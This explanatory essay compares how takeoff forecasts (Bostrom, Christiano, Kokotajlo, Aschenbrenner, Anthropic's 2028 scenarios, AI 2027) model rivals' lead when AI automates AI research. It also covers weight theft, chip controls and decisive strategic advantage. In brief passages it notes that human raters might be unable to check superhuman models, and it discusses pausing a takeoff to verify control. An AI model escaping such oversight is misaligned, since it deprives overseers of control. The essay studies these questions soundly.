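# How takeoff models and scenario forecasts depict rival developers reaching automated AI research

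## The automation threshold and how a lead over rivals is measured

In forecasts of artificial intelligence, a takeoff is a period when AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, much faster than past progress would suggest. Most recent forecasters expect it to begin when AI systems can do the work of the people who build them. Some forecasters write scenarios, which are dated narratives about companies and governments. Others build quantitative models, which use equations to calculate the pace of progress from computing power and research labour. All of them have to decide how far the leading developer is ahead of its rivals when AI takes over AI research, and what happens to that lead afterwards. Forecasters who model a single developer decide this implicitly by leaving rivals out.

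The automation threshold is the point at which AI systems can do nearly all of the research work at an AI company, which includes choosing questions, designing experiments, writing the code for them, running them on large stocks of chips and interpreting the results. Companies have already handed much of this work to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work while people supervised only in broad terms, up from 1% in March.

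Crossing the automation threshold might speed up progress simply because there would be so many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate their number by taking the tokens (word fragments) that a developer's chips can generate in a day and dividing by the tokens an AI system uses on a task worth one researcher's working day. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that is equivalent to about twenty million researchers, or between two million and two hundred million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI with expert research skill needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems, and one that needed more would shrink the workforce in proportion.

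Automated researchers also create a feedback loop, because they build better AI, which makes for better or cheaper automated researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this loop could run on software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Whether it accelerates or peters out depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, a quantity modellers call the returns to software research, or r. Using existing estimates of r, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. They caution that this holds only if nothing else slows progress, and several things could: experiments need chips, training runs can last three months or more, and some research tasks may remain hard to automate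 for a long time.

The rivals' position matters because of the tenfold speedup. Two companies that are six months apart today sell broadly comparable products, and customers move between them. If one starts to make a year's progress every five weeks while the other does not, it will make about five years' progress in six months. Chan and colleagues point out that the checks between states and between companies work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest, and that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Rivals who see this coming have a reason to threaten or attack first. But if several developers cross the threshold close together, each still faces competitors of similar strength afterward.

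### Which milestone comes first

Forecasters define the automation threshold differently, so "three months ahead at automation" can refer to quite different moments. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, draws the finest distinctions. The first milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. An AI meets this test if a present-day company with no human coders, giving the AI 5% of its computing power, would work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* describes the milestone more simply as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

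AI 2027 used a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder. Its *Timelines Forecast* requires the company to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, again on 5% of its computing power. Each agent must also match the company's best coder and work thirty times as fast. Any system that passes this test also passes the Automated Coder test, so a developer reaches the Automated Coder milestone no later than the superhuman coder milestone.

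Neither milestone is full automation of research. A company with an Automated Coder still relies on people for research taste, the judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In the AI Futures Project's scheme, that reliance ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste equals that of the best human researcher. Forethought's ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) is at about the same point, defined as AI that can fully automate every task in AI research and development and could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI) comes later and is broader, since it covers law, medicine and all other cognitive work.

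| Milestone, in rough order of arrival | What the AI can do | Computing power allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff | 5% of the company's |
| Superhuman coder | Match the company's best coder, thirty times as fast and in thirty times the numbers | 5% of the company's |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Automate coding, and choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher | 5% of the company's for coding, 1% for research taste |
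| ASARA | Do every task in AI research and development | No fixed share |
| TED-AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including 95% of US remote jobs | Half of US AI computing power for any tenth of those jobs |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional | No fixed share |

The order of the milestones is more certain at the ends than in the middle. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to qualify as an Automated Coder but does not have to be thirty times as fast as anyone, so it could in principle arrive before a superhuman coder. The step from research skill to general skill is also guesswork, and the AI Futures Project describes its own translation between the two as very rough.

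In the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, moved his median date for the first of these milestones, the Automated Coder, from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group's next update moved its dates slightly earlier again.

### Lag, gap and catch-up time

People who say that one developer is "six months ahead" may mean one of three things. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. If the leader had a system in January and a rival finishes an equally good one in June, the lag is five months. The capability gap is the difference between the two developers' capabilities on the same day. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped, which is also the longest the leader could pause without losing first place.

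The three measures of a lead are roughly equivalent while progress is steady, but they need to be distinguished once the pace changes. Comparing them requires a unit of capability. The most convenient is a year of ordinary progress, meaning the amount the leader gained in a year before automation.

Suppose the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, L months later. Write C(t) for the leader's capability at time t. The follower's capability at that time is whatever the leader's was L months earlier, C(t − L), and the gap between them is

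gap(t) = C(t) − C(t − L).

The right-hand side is the leader's gain over the last L months, so the gap equals the lag multiplied by the leader's average speed during those months. The gap depends on the follower only through L.

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader. Before the leader crosses the threshold, it moves at ordinary speed, so the gap is six months of ordinary progress. Once across, it moves at ten times that speed from the first day. After one month, the leader's last six months consist of five ordinary months and one fast one, so the gap has grown to 15 months of ordinary progress. The gap is 33 months after three months and five years after six, when all of the leader's last six months have been fast. The lag in calendar time is still six months, and the follower reaches the threshold exactly six months after the leader did.

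From then on, both run at ten times the old speed, and the gap stays at five years while they keep that pace. If the leader is still accelerating, the gap keeps growing. If the leader hits a limit and slows, the gap closes, and the follower reaches the same plateau six months after the leader. The length of the lag therefore doesn't determine whether the leader pulls away.

The example overstates how suddenly the gap opens, because no one expects the multiplier to jump from one to ten at once. The rise is more gradual in Chan and colleagues' figures, where software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The pace reaches ten times its starting value after roughly seventeen months. Between five and six doublings fall within the last six of those months, compared with one and a third in an ordinary half-year. A six-month lag at that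 point would be worth a little over two years of ordinary progress. That is less than half the five years that a constant tenfold speed would give, because the leader reaches that speed only at the end of the six months.

Catch-up time differs again because it depends on how fast the follower can progress. Suppose the leader in the first example stops six months after crossing the threshold, when it is ahead by five years of progress at the old speed. The follower is just reaching the threshold, so the calendar lag is six months however long catching up takes. If the follower now works at ten times the old speed, it needs six months to catch up. If something such as a chip shortage keeps it from automating its research, it needs five years. If it can copy what the leader has done, it may need only weeks.

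All of this rests on conditions that no real pair of developers meets. The follower must take the same path as the leader, so that it moves as fast at each level of capability as the leader did at that level. Two companies that bet on different methods will not do this. The follower must also have the same chips and staff on reaching each level that the leader had on reaching it. Since companies keep buying chips, a follower that matches the leader's current spending will reach each level with more chips than the leader had, and will catch up slightly. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips may cross the threshold only six months late and then fall steadily further behind. Finally, there must be no diffusion, meaning that the follower learns nothing from the leader through publications, hiring, imitation, theft or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). This last condition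 is the least realistic, and some later modellers represent diffusion with a separate equation.

### The older argument about slow and fast takeoffs

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. He answered by comparing the length of the takeoff with the usual lag between competing projects. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If its length falls between these ranges, either outcome is possible.

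Bostrom looked to the technology races of the Cold War for the usual lag between rivals. The second power followed the first after about 49 months with the fission bomb and 36 with the fusion bomb. The lag was four months for satellites and for intercontinental missiles, one month for human spaceflight, and five years for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. These six lags vary widely, and several of the cases involved espionage, so they support little more than Bostrom's own reading that lags of a few months to a few years are typical.

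Current forecasts are mostly inconclusive on this test. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within one year and a 60% chance that it does so within three. A lag of several months is short compared with three years, but not compared with one.

Bostrom saw that the total length of the takeoff is a crude measure. In a one-year takeoff, the first nine months might bring the AI only to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and the last three might take it from there to superintelligence. A rival six months behind would begin its takeoff before the leader finished, but the leader would reach superintelligence three months before the rival even reached the point of self-improvement. By the identity above, the leader's advantage depends on how much of the gain falls within the last L months,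 and that can be nearly all of it when a takeoff starts slowly and ends fast.

In the same chapter, Bostrom wrote that the lead will be smaller if followers can easily copy the leader's ideas. But he doubted that the effect of this diffusion keeps growing with the lead. A rival too far behind may be unable to use the leader's advances, and competitors cannot hire disgruntled employees away from a leader whose research staff consists of AI.

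Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought a lone winner was unlikely. In a guest note in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group discussion of a chapter by Bostrom, he argued that new technologies normally spread because a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, while a team that spends a hundred times as much would need only a hundredfold jump. AI companies' budgets have since grown a great deal. According to Chan and colleagues, these companies now deploy more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined.

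Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) gave a broader reason to expect the leading developer to have close rivals. Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world before the strongest ones exist. The essay also offered a checkable definition of "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even this "slow" growth would be unprecedented. Many readers concluded from the essay that no project could pull far ahead, because others would always be only slightly less advanced.

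Kokotajlo disputed that inference in 2019. A country thirty years ahead of all others during the Industrial Revolution could plausibly have conquered them. If the future resembles the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, the equivalent lead is between four months and three years, and leads of that size are common in technology. Kokotajlo also did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions that would change little. Kokotajlo put the chance at 30% or more that a single project could gain a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff. Christiano replied that a project that hoards its inventions cuts itself off from trade while still needing to buy chips, energy and data from others, and that projects that trade would overtake it.

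A few months later Kokotajlo found a different fault in the argument, one that none of the critics had caught. The argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its advantage in time stays fixed, which is the identity again. A half-year lead then amounts to five years of ordinary progress once the whole field speeds up tenfold. But if nine-tenths of the leader's progress comes from discoveries open to all, the same speedup affects both developers nearly equally, and the gap in ideas hardly changes. The follower can then cover a gap of half a year's ordinary progress in about eighteen days.

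Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument but kept part of its conclusion. He still thought that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead.

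## Situational Awareness and Anthropic's 2028 scenarios: a lead that security and chip controls decide

In Kokotajlo's corrected argument, a leader's advantage in ideas grows only if rivals cannot obtain those ideas. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a forecast on the same point in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series published in June 2024. In his forecast the United States leads China, and the size of its lead depends mostly on how well American companies guard their discoveries. In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios about the same countries, in which chips matter more than secrets.

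Aschenbrenner wrote the essays soon after leaving OpenAI, where he had spent a year researching how to control AI systems smarter than people. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over what it saw as a leak, and that alongside the essays he launched a fund to invest in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund collapsed in July 2026 and then returned with a $400 million bet. By November he was exploring a relaunch, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. He has therefore had a financial stake in fast AI progress, but less of one in his claims about espionage.

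### A decade of algorithmic progress in a year

Aschenbrenner thought AI could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. His chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates how many automated researchers could then run. He assumed a fleet of chips equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia A100s, which each cost about a dollar an hour. At the 2024 price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo model, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the fleet would produce around a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so the fleet would do as much thinking as roughly 200 million people working day and night, or 100 million if half the chips were used for experiments.

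The figure of 100 tokens a minute is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Chan and colleagues allow 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, and at that rate the same half of the fleet would equal about 24 million researchers.

Aschenbrenner expected these researchers to start at about five times human speed. By the rule he used, a developer can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces each group of 125, so 100 million researchers become about a million working at roughly 100 times human speed. He predicted that the researchers would quickly find ways to make themselves run 10 or 100 times faster, and that 100 million of them would soon be working at 100 times human speed. As evidence, he cited Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came out a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times as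 fast, and scored similarly on reasoning tests.

All this labour would go into better algorithms. Human researchers had been improving the efficiency of algorithms by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of three) each year. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to fit a decade of that progress, a factor of 100,000, into a year or less. About a million times more research effort would thus make progress ten times faster.

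He chose the factor of ten as a conservative figure and did not derive it. It is far enough below a million to leave room for bottlenecks. He thought the most important bottleneck was the supply of chips for experiments, but argued that automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of each chip. Colleagues at AI companies had told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would reduce the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. This evidence is informal, but it bears directly on how much researchers can get out of each chip.

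The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury. Bradbury argued that tens of thousands of academics study machine learning but contribute little to the most advanced models, presumably because they lack chips. If so, adding many more researchers without more chips would not achieve much either. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had not worked on language models at all, and that those who did lacked the detailed knowledge built up inside the companies. His reply also supports his view of rivals, since it implies that skilled people without the leader's know-how fall far behind.

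To argue that the acceleration would sustain itself, he compared a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency over about four years with the growth in a leading company's research staff, which he put at perhaps tenfold. These figures imply that r, as defined in the previous section, is about 2, well above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining software progress. But he also said that computing power had been growing about as fast as algorithmic efficiency. Some of the gain must have come from the extra experiments this allowed, so the returns with a fixed stock of chips are probably lower.

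Aschenbrenner also described a slower path, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, by three times or more in 2027–28, when it can do over 90% of the work, and by ten times or more in 2028–29. A rival that stayed six months behind throughout would trail by 9 to 12 months of ordinary progress when research is 1.5 to 2 times faster, 18 months when it is three times faster and five years when it is ten times faster.

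### What a lead over China is worth

*Situational Awareness* contains several figures for the American lead, and they do different jobs.

| Lead over China | What Aschenbrenner attached to it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Over a year | The position in 2024, when the Chinese model Yi-Large reached the level of GPT-4 | One comparison of public models |
| "Years" in algorithms, worth a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger | The position a few years later if American companies keep their secrets | Extrapolated trend |
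| One to three years | Military superiority like that of the US-led coalition over Iraq in 1991 | Historical analogy |
| One to two years | A reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe | Stipulated |
| One to two months | No margin for safety | Stipulated |
| "Mere months" | Possibly a decisive military advantage, if the takeoff is fast | Inferred from the speed of takeoff |
| None | The result if China steals an automated AI researcher | Follows from the theft |

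The figure of 10 to 100 times restates an assumed lead in time. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold advantage takes four. Aschenbrenner's evidence for a lead that long was that Western companies had made all the recent breakthroughs and had stopped publishing them.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, compares a lead in superintelligence to the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. The coalition was no larger than the Iraqi army, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours with 292 dead against at least 20,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. Gaining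 that advantage would require factories to build weapons about as fast as AI designs them. Aschenbrenner thought robots would build more robot factories, a forecast that depends on many more steps than the one about software.

Aschenbrenner also thought a long lead would matter for safety, because the leader might need to stop for six months in the middle of the takeoff to check that its systems were under control. A country two years ahead could do this and still lead by 18 months, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would not stop. The chapter *Superalignment* explains that he wanted the pause because AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in under a year, and people who train a model by rating its answers could then no longer tell whether the answers were good.

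So a two-month lead might be enough to win but too short to be safe. Aschenbrenner called such a win pyrrhic. He did not expect a treaty to help, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He preferred that America wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference. But he noted that a country about to fall permanently behind has a strong incentive to attack the leader's data centres first.

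### How theft would erase the lead

*Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner's chapter on security, distinguishes between the theft of algorithmic secrets, the methods for building a model, and the theft of weights, the file of numbers that is the finished model. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would have been worth little to China in 2024, but the companies were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI. Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

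Stolen methods would make the two countries roughly equal in algorithms, so the contest would depend on computing power. Aschenbrenner thought China could compete there too. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip seemed only two to three times worse than Nvidia's on performance per dollar, although he was unsure how many China could make. The largest clusters would also need enormous amounts of electricity, and in the previous decade China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

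Stolen weights would matter more, because if China copied an automated researcher just as the takeoff began, it could start its own takeoff at once, however far behind it had been. It might overtake the United States if it took fewer precautions. Aschenbrenner said this scenario worried him most, and AI 2027 later made weight theft a turning point in its plot.

Some critics argue that stolen methods are useless without the practical skill to apply them. Aschenbrenner answered that Chinese companies had already acquired this skill by training their own large models, and that the methods they lacked could be explained in an hour-long phone call.

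His evidence on security was fairly strong for 2024. Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 on a scale where even a chance of resisting the most capable states required level 4. A Google employee had taken AI code out of the company by pasting it into a notes application and saving it as PDF files. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, separately told The Washington Times (2024) that staff at leading AI companies worked on their laptops at a nearby Starbucks. These examples make theft look easy, but they don't show how much of the lead a theft would remove.

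### Why the American companies merge

Better security slows research, and Aschenbrenner accepted that the slowdown might be 10%. The country gains if every company tightens its security, but a company that does so alone loses ground to its American competitors. A company that pauses for safety has the same problem.

In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would take charge and end this competition. He expected the field to narrow to two or three leading players if the government did not intervene. Once officials understood what was coming, probably by 2027 or 2028, the companies would "voluntarily" merge into a national effort, perhaps as a joint venture with the cloud providers and the Defense Department. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the takeoff to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to exist by 2030.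 His other main reasons for a state project were that only the government could resist Chinese espionage and that no chief executive should command such a weapon.

He said he was mainly predicting the merger, not judging whether it was desirable. His precedents were the Manhattan Project and the sudden response to Covid in March 2020. They show that governments can move fast after a slow start, but neither required a government to merge several rich companies that were competing to sell the same product.

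Everything *Situational Awareness* says about spending a lead depends on this merger. Suppose China is two years behind and two American companies are two months apart. The leading company can pause for only two months before it loses first place, however far behind China is. In May 2026 the companies were still close rivals. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), described them as changing places on the leaderboards every month. If the threshold arrives before the merger, several American companies will cross it separately, and Aschenbrenner gave no figures for the gaps between them.

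### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios that differ in what American policymakers do in 2026. In the first, policymakers stop chip smuggling to China, close Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, and act against distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't get the capabilities that American companies release that year until 2029 or 2030. In the second, policymakers leave the gaps open or loosen the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic estimated that the American lead when it wrote the paper was "at least several months", but called such estimates uncertain.

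To argue that chips matter, Anthropic cited an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cited a study finding that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. So far, these figures count against Aschenbrenner's expectation that China could build enough to catch up. As evidence of gaps in the controls, Anthropic pointed to a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of servers diverted to China, and to a press report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. US export law covers the sale of chips but not their use from abroad.

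Anthropic says the other way Chinese companies keep up is distillation, in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. Arbel and Tokson repeat Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese developers through roughly 24,000 accounts. Anthropic did not list stolen methods or weights among the ways China keeps up. Aschenbrenner's window of 12 to 24 months ended in June 2026, so either China took the secrets unnoticed or it has stayed close without them.

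Anthropic wrote that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible" but did not calculate it. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. He didn't derive this either, but Aschenbrenner's trends give the same answer. If chips and algorithms each add half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold advantage in chips equals two years of growth in chips alone, or one year of growth in both.

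The same conversion roughly reproduces Anthropic's bad scenario. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed exports of advanced chips. A twofold advantage converts to a lead of four to seven months.

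The conversion from computing power to lead time does not match the current lead. Alexander put the American advantage in total computing power at about tenfold already, which should mean a lead of at least a year, but Anthropic claimed only several months. Distillation may explain the difference. National totals may also be a poor guide to how much computing power one company can put into one model.

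Both of Anthropic's scenarios include AI-accelerated research, but neither quantifies the speedup. In the good scenario, more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI that does research speeds up this cycle. In the bad one, Chinese companies use American models for their own research. This is an important difference from Aschenbrenner's account, because it lets a follower speed up before it has built or stolen an automated researcher.

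Anthropic expects something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028. If American research then runs ten times as fast as before, a three-month lag equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Anthropic calls that gap "neck-and-neck", which would be odd unless the speedup is much milder or Chinese companies keep copying at the new pace. Aschenbrenner, who expected the tenfold speedup, thought a lead of a few months might be decisive.

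In Anthropic's good scenario, a small number of American companies share the frontier without merging, and Anthropic does not say how far apart they are. Anthropic worries that close Chinese competition would push companies to release models without proper testing, but it does not consider in its scenarios whether close competition among American companies would do the same.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and accuses them of copying its models. Fewer chips for them, penalties for distillation and government help in exporting American AI would all be good for its business. The chip figures come from outside analysts, but the distillation figures come from Anthropic itself, and outsiders would find them hard to check.

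### Leaks, and the effects of racing

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead in AI can last. Their best example is o1, the first OpenAI model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI explained little about how it worked when it released the model in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach succeeded. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too.

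Guards and vetted staff would not have prevented this, because the product itself revealed the most valuable fact. OpenAI could have kept it secret only by not releasing o1. Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy concerns the details of a breakthrough, which he thought only a few dozen people at a company really need to know. He pointed to trading firms that protect methods an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. He also cited the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly withheld his measurements of graphite in 1940. German physicists had a wrong measurement and nothing to check it against, so they abandoned graphite for heavy water, which badly set back their bomb project. Fermi could hide the fact that an approach worked because he had no product to sell.

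Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and manufacturing skill. This supports Anthropic's argument more than Aschenbrenner's, because China lacks the lithography and a leaked idea is less useful to a company without the chips to exploit it. Anthropic makes the same point about distillation, which requires a minimum amount of computing power to do well.

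They also doubt that self-improving AI would make a lead permanent. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity ultimately limiting progress, and think competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. That is right only if the leader has slowed down by then, because even a short lag behind a fast-moving leader can be a large gap in capability.

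Another objection is that talk of a race shortens the lead. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, warned that an American Manhattan Project for AI could backfire, and proposed deterrence and international cooperation instead (as reported by Fortune, 2025). Aschenbrenner's own premises strengthen the objection, because he believed that China had not yet grasped what AGI would mean and would make an extraordinary effort once it did. A trillion-dollar American project at a secret site would be one of the fastest ways to make China understand.

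His answer was that China would notice anyway, as AI companies became worth trillions of dollars and AI began to replace software engineers. Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and it supports talks with Chinese experts on safety. Alexander considered a version of the objection about chips, in which a large American lead frightens China into making chip production its top priority. He found this too clever, since it would mean keeping America's lead small now to make it larger later. He thought China already wanted its own chip industry so badly that selling it American chips would not change its plans.

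## AI 2027: one leading company with rivals 3 to 9 months behind

Aschenbrenner's worst case was that China would steal an automated AI researcher just as the takeoff began. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) builds its scenario around a similar theft. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field, and its main rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. The scenario gives dates, shares of computing power and research speeds, so readers can work out how far apart the two companies are at each stage.

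AI 2027 puts the other developers 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain in late 2025, but doesn't derive this range. It gives some reasoning for its estimate that DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026, based on the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI. DeepSeek's R1 came out about a month after the full version of OpenAI's o1 and was similarly good. But OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months, so it presumably had something as good as R1 well before o1's release. This is a sensible reason to think the gap was longer than a month, but it doesn't show that the gap was six months.

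The later figures are informed guesses too. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played companies and governments, and collected comments from more than a hundred people. In a note added to the web edition in November 2025, the AI Futures Project said that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI and that its median dates were somewhat later.

### The lag shrinks while the gap grows

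The scenario measures research speed with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of all AI progress and continues at its usual rate.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent | Other American companies | Computing power |
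|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | – | 3–9 months behind | 3–9 months behind | – |
| First half of 2026 | 1.5 | 6 months behind | – | China has 12% of the world total, and DeepCent uses almost half of that |
| January–February 2027 | 3 | Steals OpenBrain's best model | – | OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent, and the other American companies together have five times as much |
| June–July 2027 | 10 | – | About 6 months behind | – |
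| August 2027 | 25 | 2 months behind, multiplier of 10 | – | OpenBrain 20%, DeepCent 10%, other American companies 50% |
| September–October 2027 | 50 | 2 months behind | – | – |
| November 2027 (race ending) | – | 3 months behind | – | – |
| December 2027 (slowdown ending) | – | Level | Merged into OpenBrain | OpenBrain 50%, DeepCent 10% |
| February 2028 (slowdown ending) | 200 | Close behind, multiplier of 150 | Merged into OpenBrain | – |

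Between mid-2026 and August 2027, DeepCent cuts its calendar lag behind OpenBrain from six months to two but falls much further behind in capability. In mid-2026, OpenBrain's research runs at 1.5 times normal speed, so the six-month lag equals nine months of ordinary research. In the two months to August 2027, OpenBrain's research speed rises from 10 to 25 times normal, so the two-month lag equals around three years of ordinary research. In October the lag is still two months, but it equals at least six years of ordinary research.

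These are years of research by human staff. They overstate the difference in what the systems can do, because each further year would achieve less as ideas get harder to find.

In August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has a multiplier of 10. These figures are consistent, since OpenBrain had a multiplier of 10 in June.

The other American companies do worse. In July 2027 they release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind in time and more than two years behind in research progress. Their best unreleased models may be somewhat better. They lag partly because their chips are split among several companies. In the slowdown ending, the five largest sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total by 30 percentage points. Before the sale, they therefore averaged a little over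 6% each, a third of OpenBrain's share and less than DeepCent's.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The speeds in the second half of the scenario draw on a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long the leading company would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. They divided this period into three steps. For each step, they guessed how long human researchers would need without AI, using a fixed stock of chips. They then shortened that time by the speedup AI would provide, which rises gradually between milestones.

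The first step is from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a superhuman coder might make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. They expected research as a whole to go only five times faster, because experiments take time to run and people still have to decide which ones to do.

AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have the remaining research skills. Otherwise, human researchers would need an estimated four years or so to develop them. It could take two years if the missing skills only require new training exercises, or five if they require much more computing power or a scientific discovery.

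In AI 2027, a superhuman AI researcher makes progress 25 times faster, a figure based mostly on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. The speedup takes about four months to rise from 5 to 25. Four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of between six and seven months.

The second step leads to a superintelligent AI researcher, whose skill is twice as far above the best human researcher's as the best human's is above that of the company's median researcher. Human staff would need 19 years to get there. The step would take nine months at a constant 25-fold speedup and less than one month at 250-fold. Because the speedup rises from 25 to 250 during the step, it takes about four months. The last step, to superintelligence in every field, would take human staff 95 years.

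Kokotajlo and Lifland modelled only the leader, OpenBrain. The last two columns of the next table add two rivals that repeat OpenBrain's progress exactly, one three months later and the other nine months later.

| Milestone | Speedup | Human-only time to the next milestone | OpenBrain in the scenario | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 | June 2027 | December 2027 |
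| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | August 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | February 2028 | August 2028 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | December 2027 | March 2028 | September 2028 |

When OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027, the rival nine months behind has just built its first superhuman coder, and the rival three months behind has had a superhuman AI researcher for a month. In human research time, the slower rival still has 118 years of work left and the faster one has more than 100. Even a rival one month behind would have 95 years left. On these dates, it hardly matters whether the initial lag is three months or nine, because so much of the progress comes in the last few weeks.

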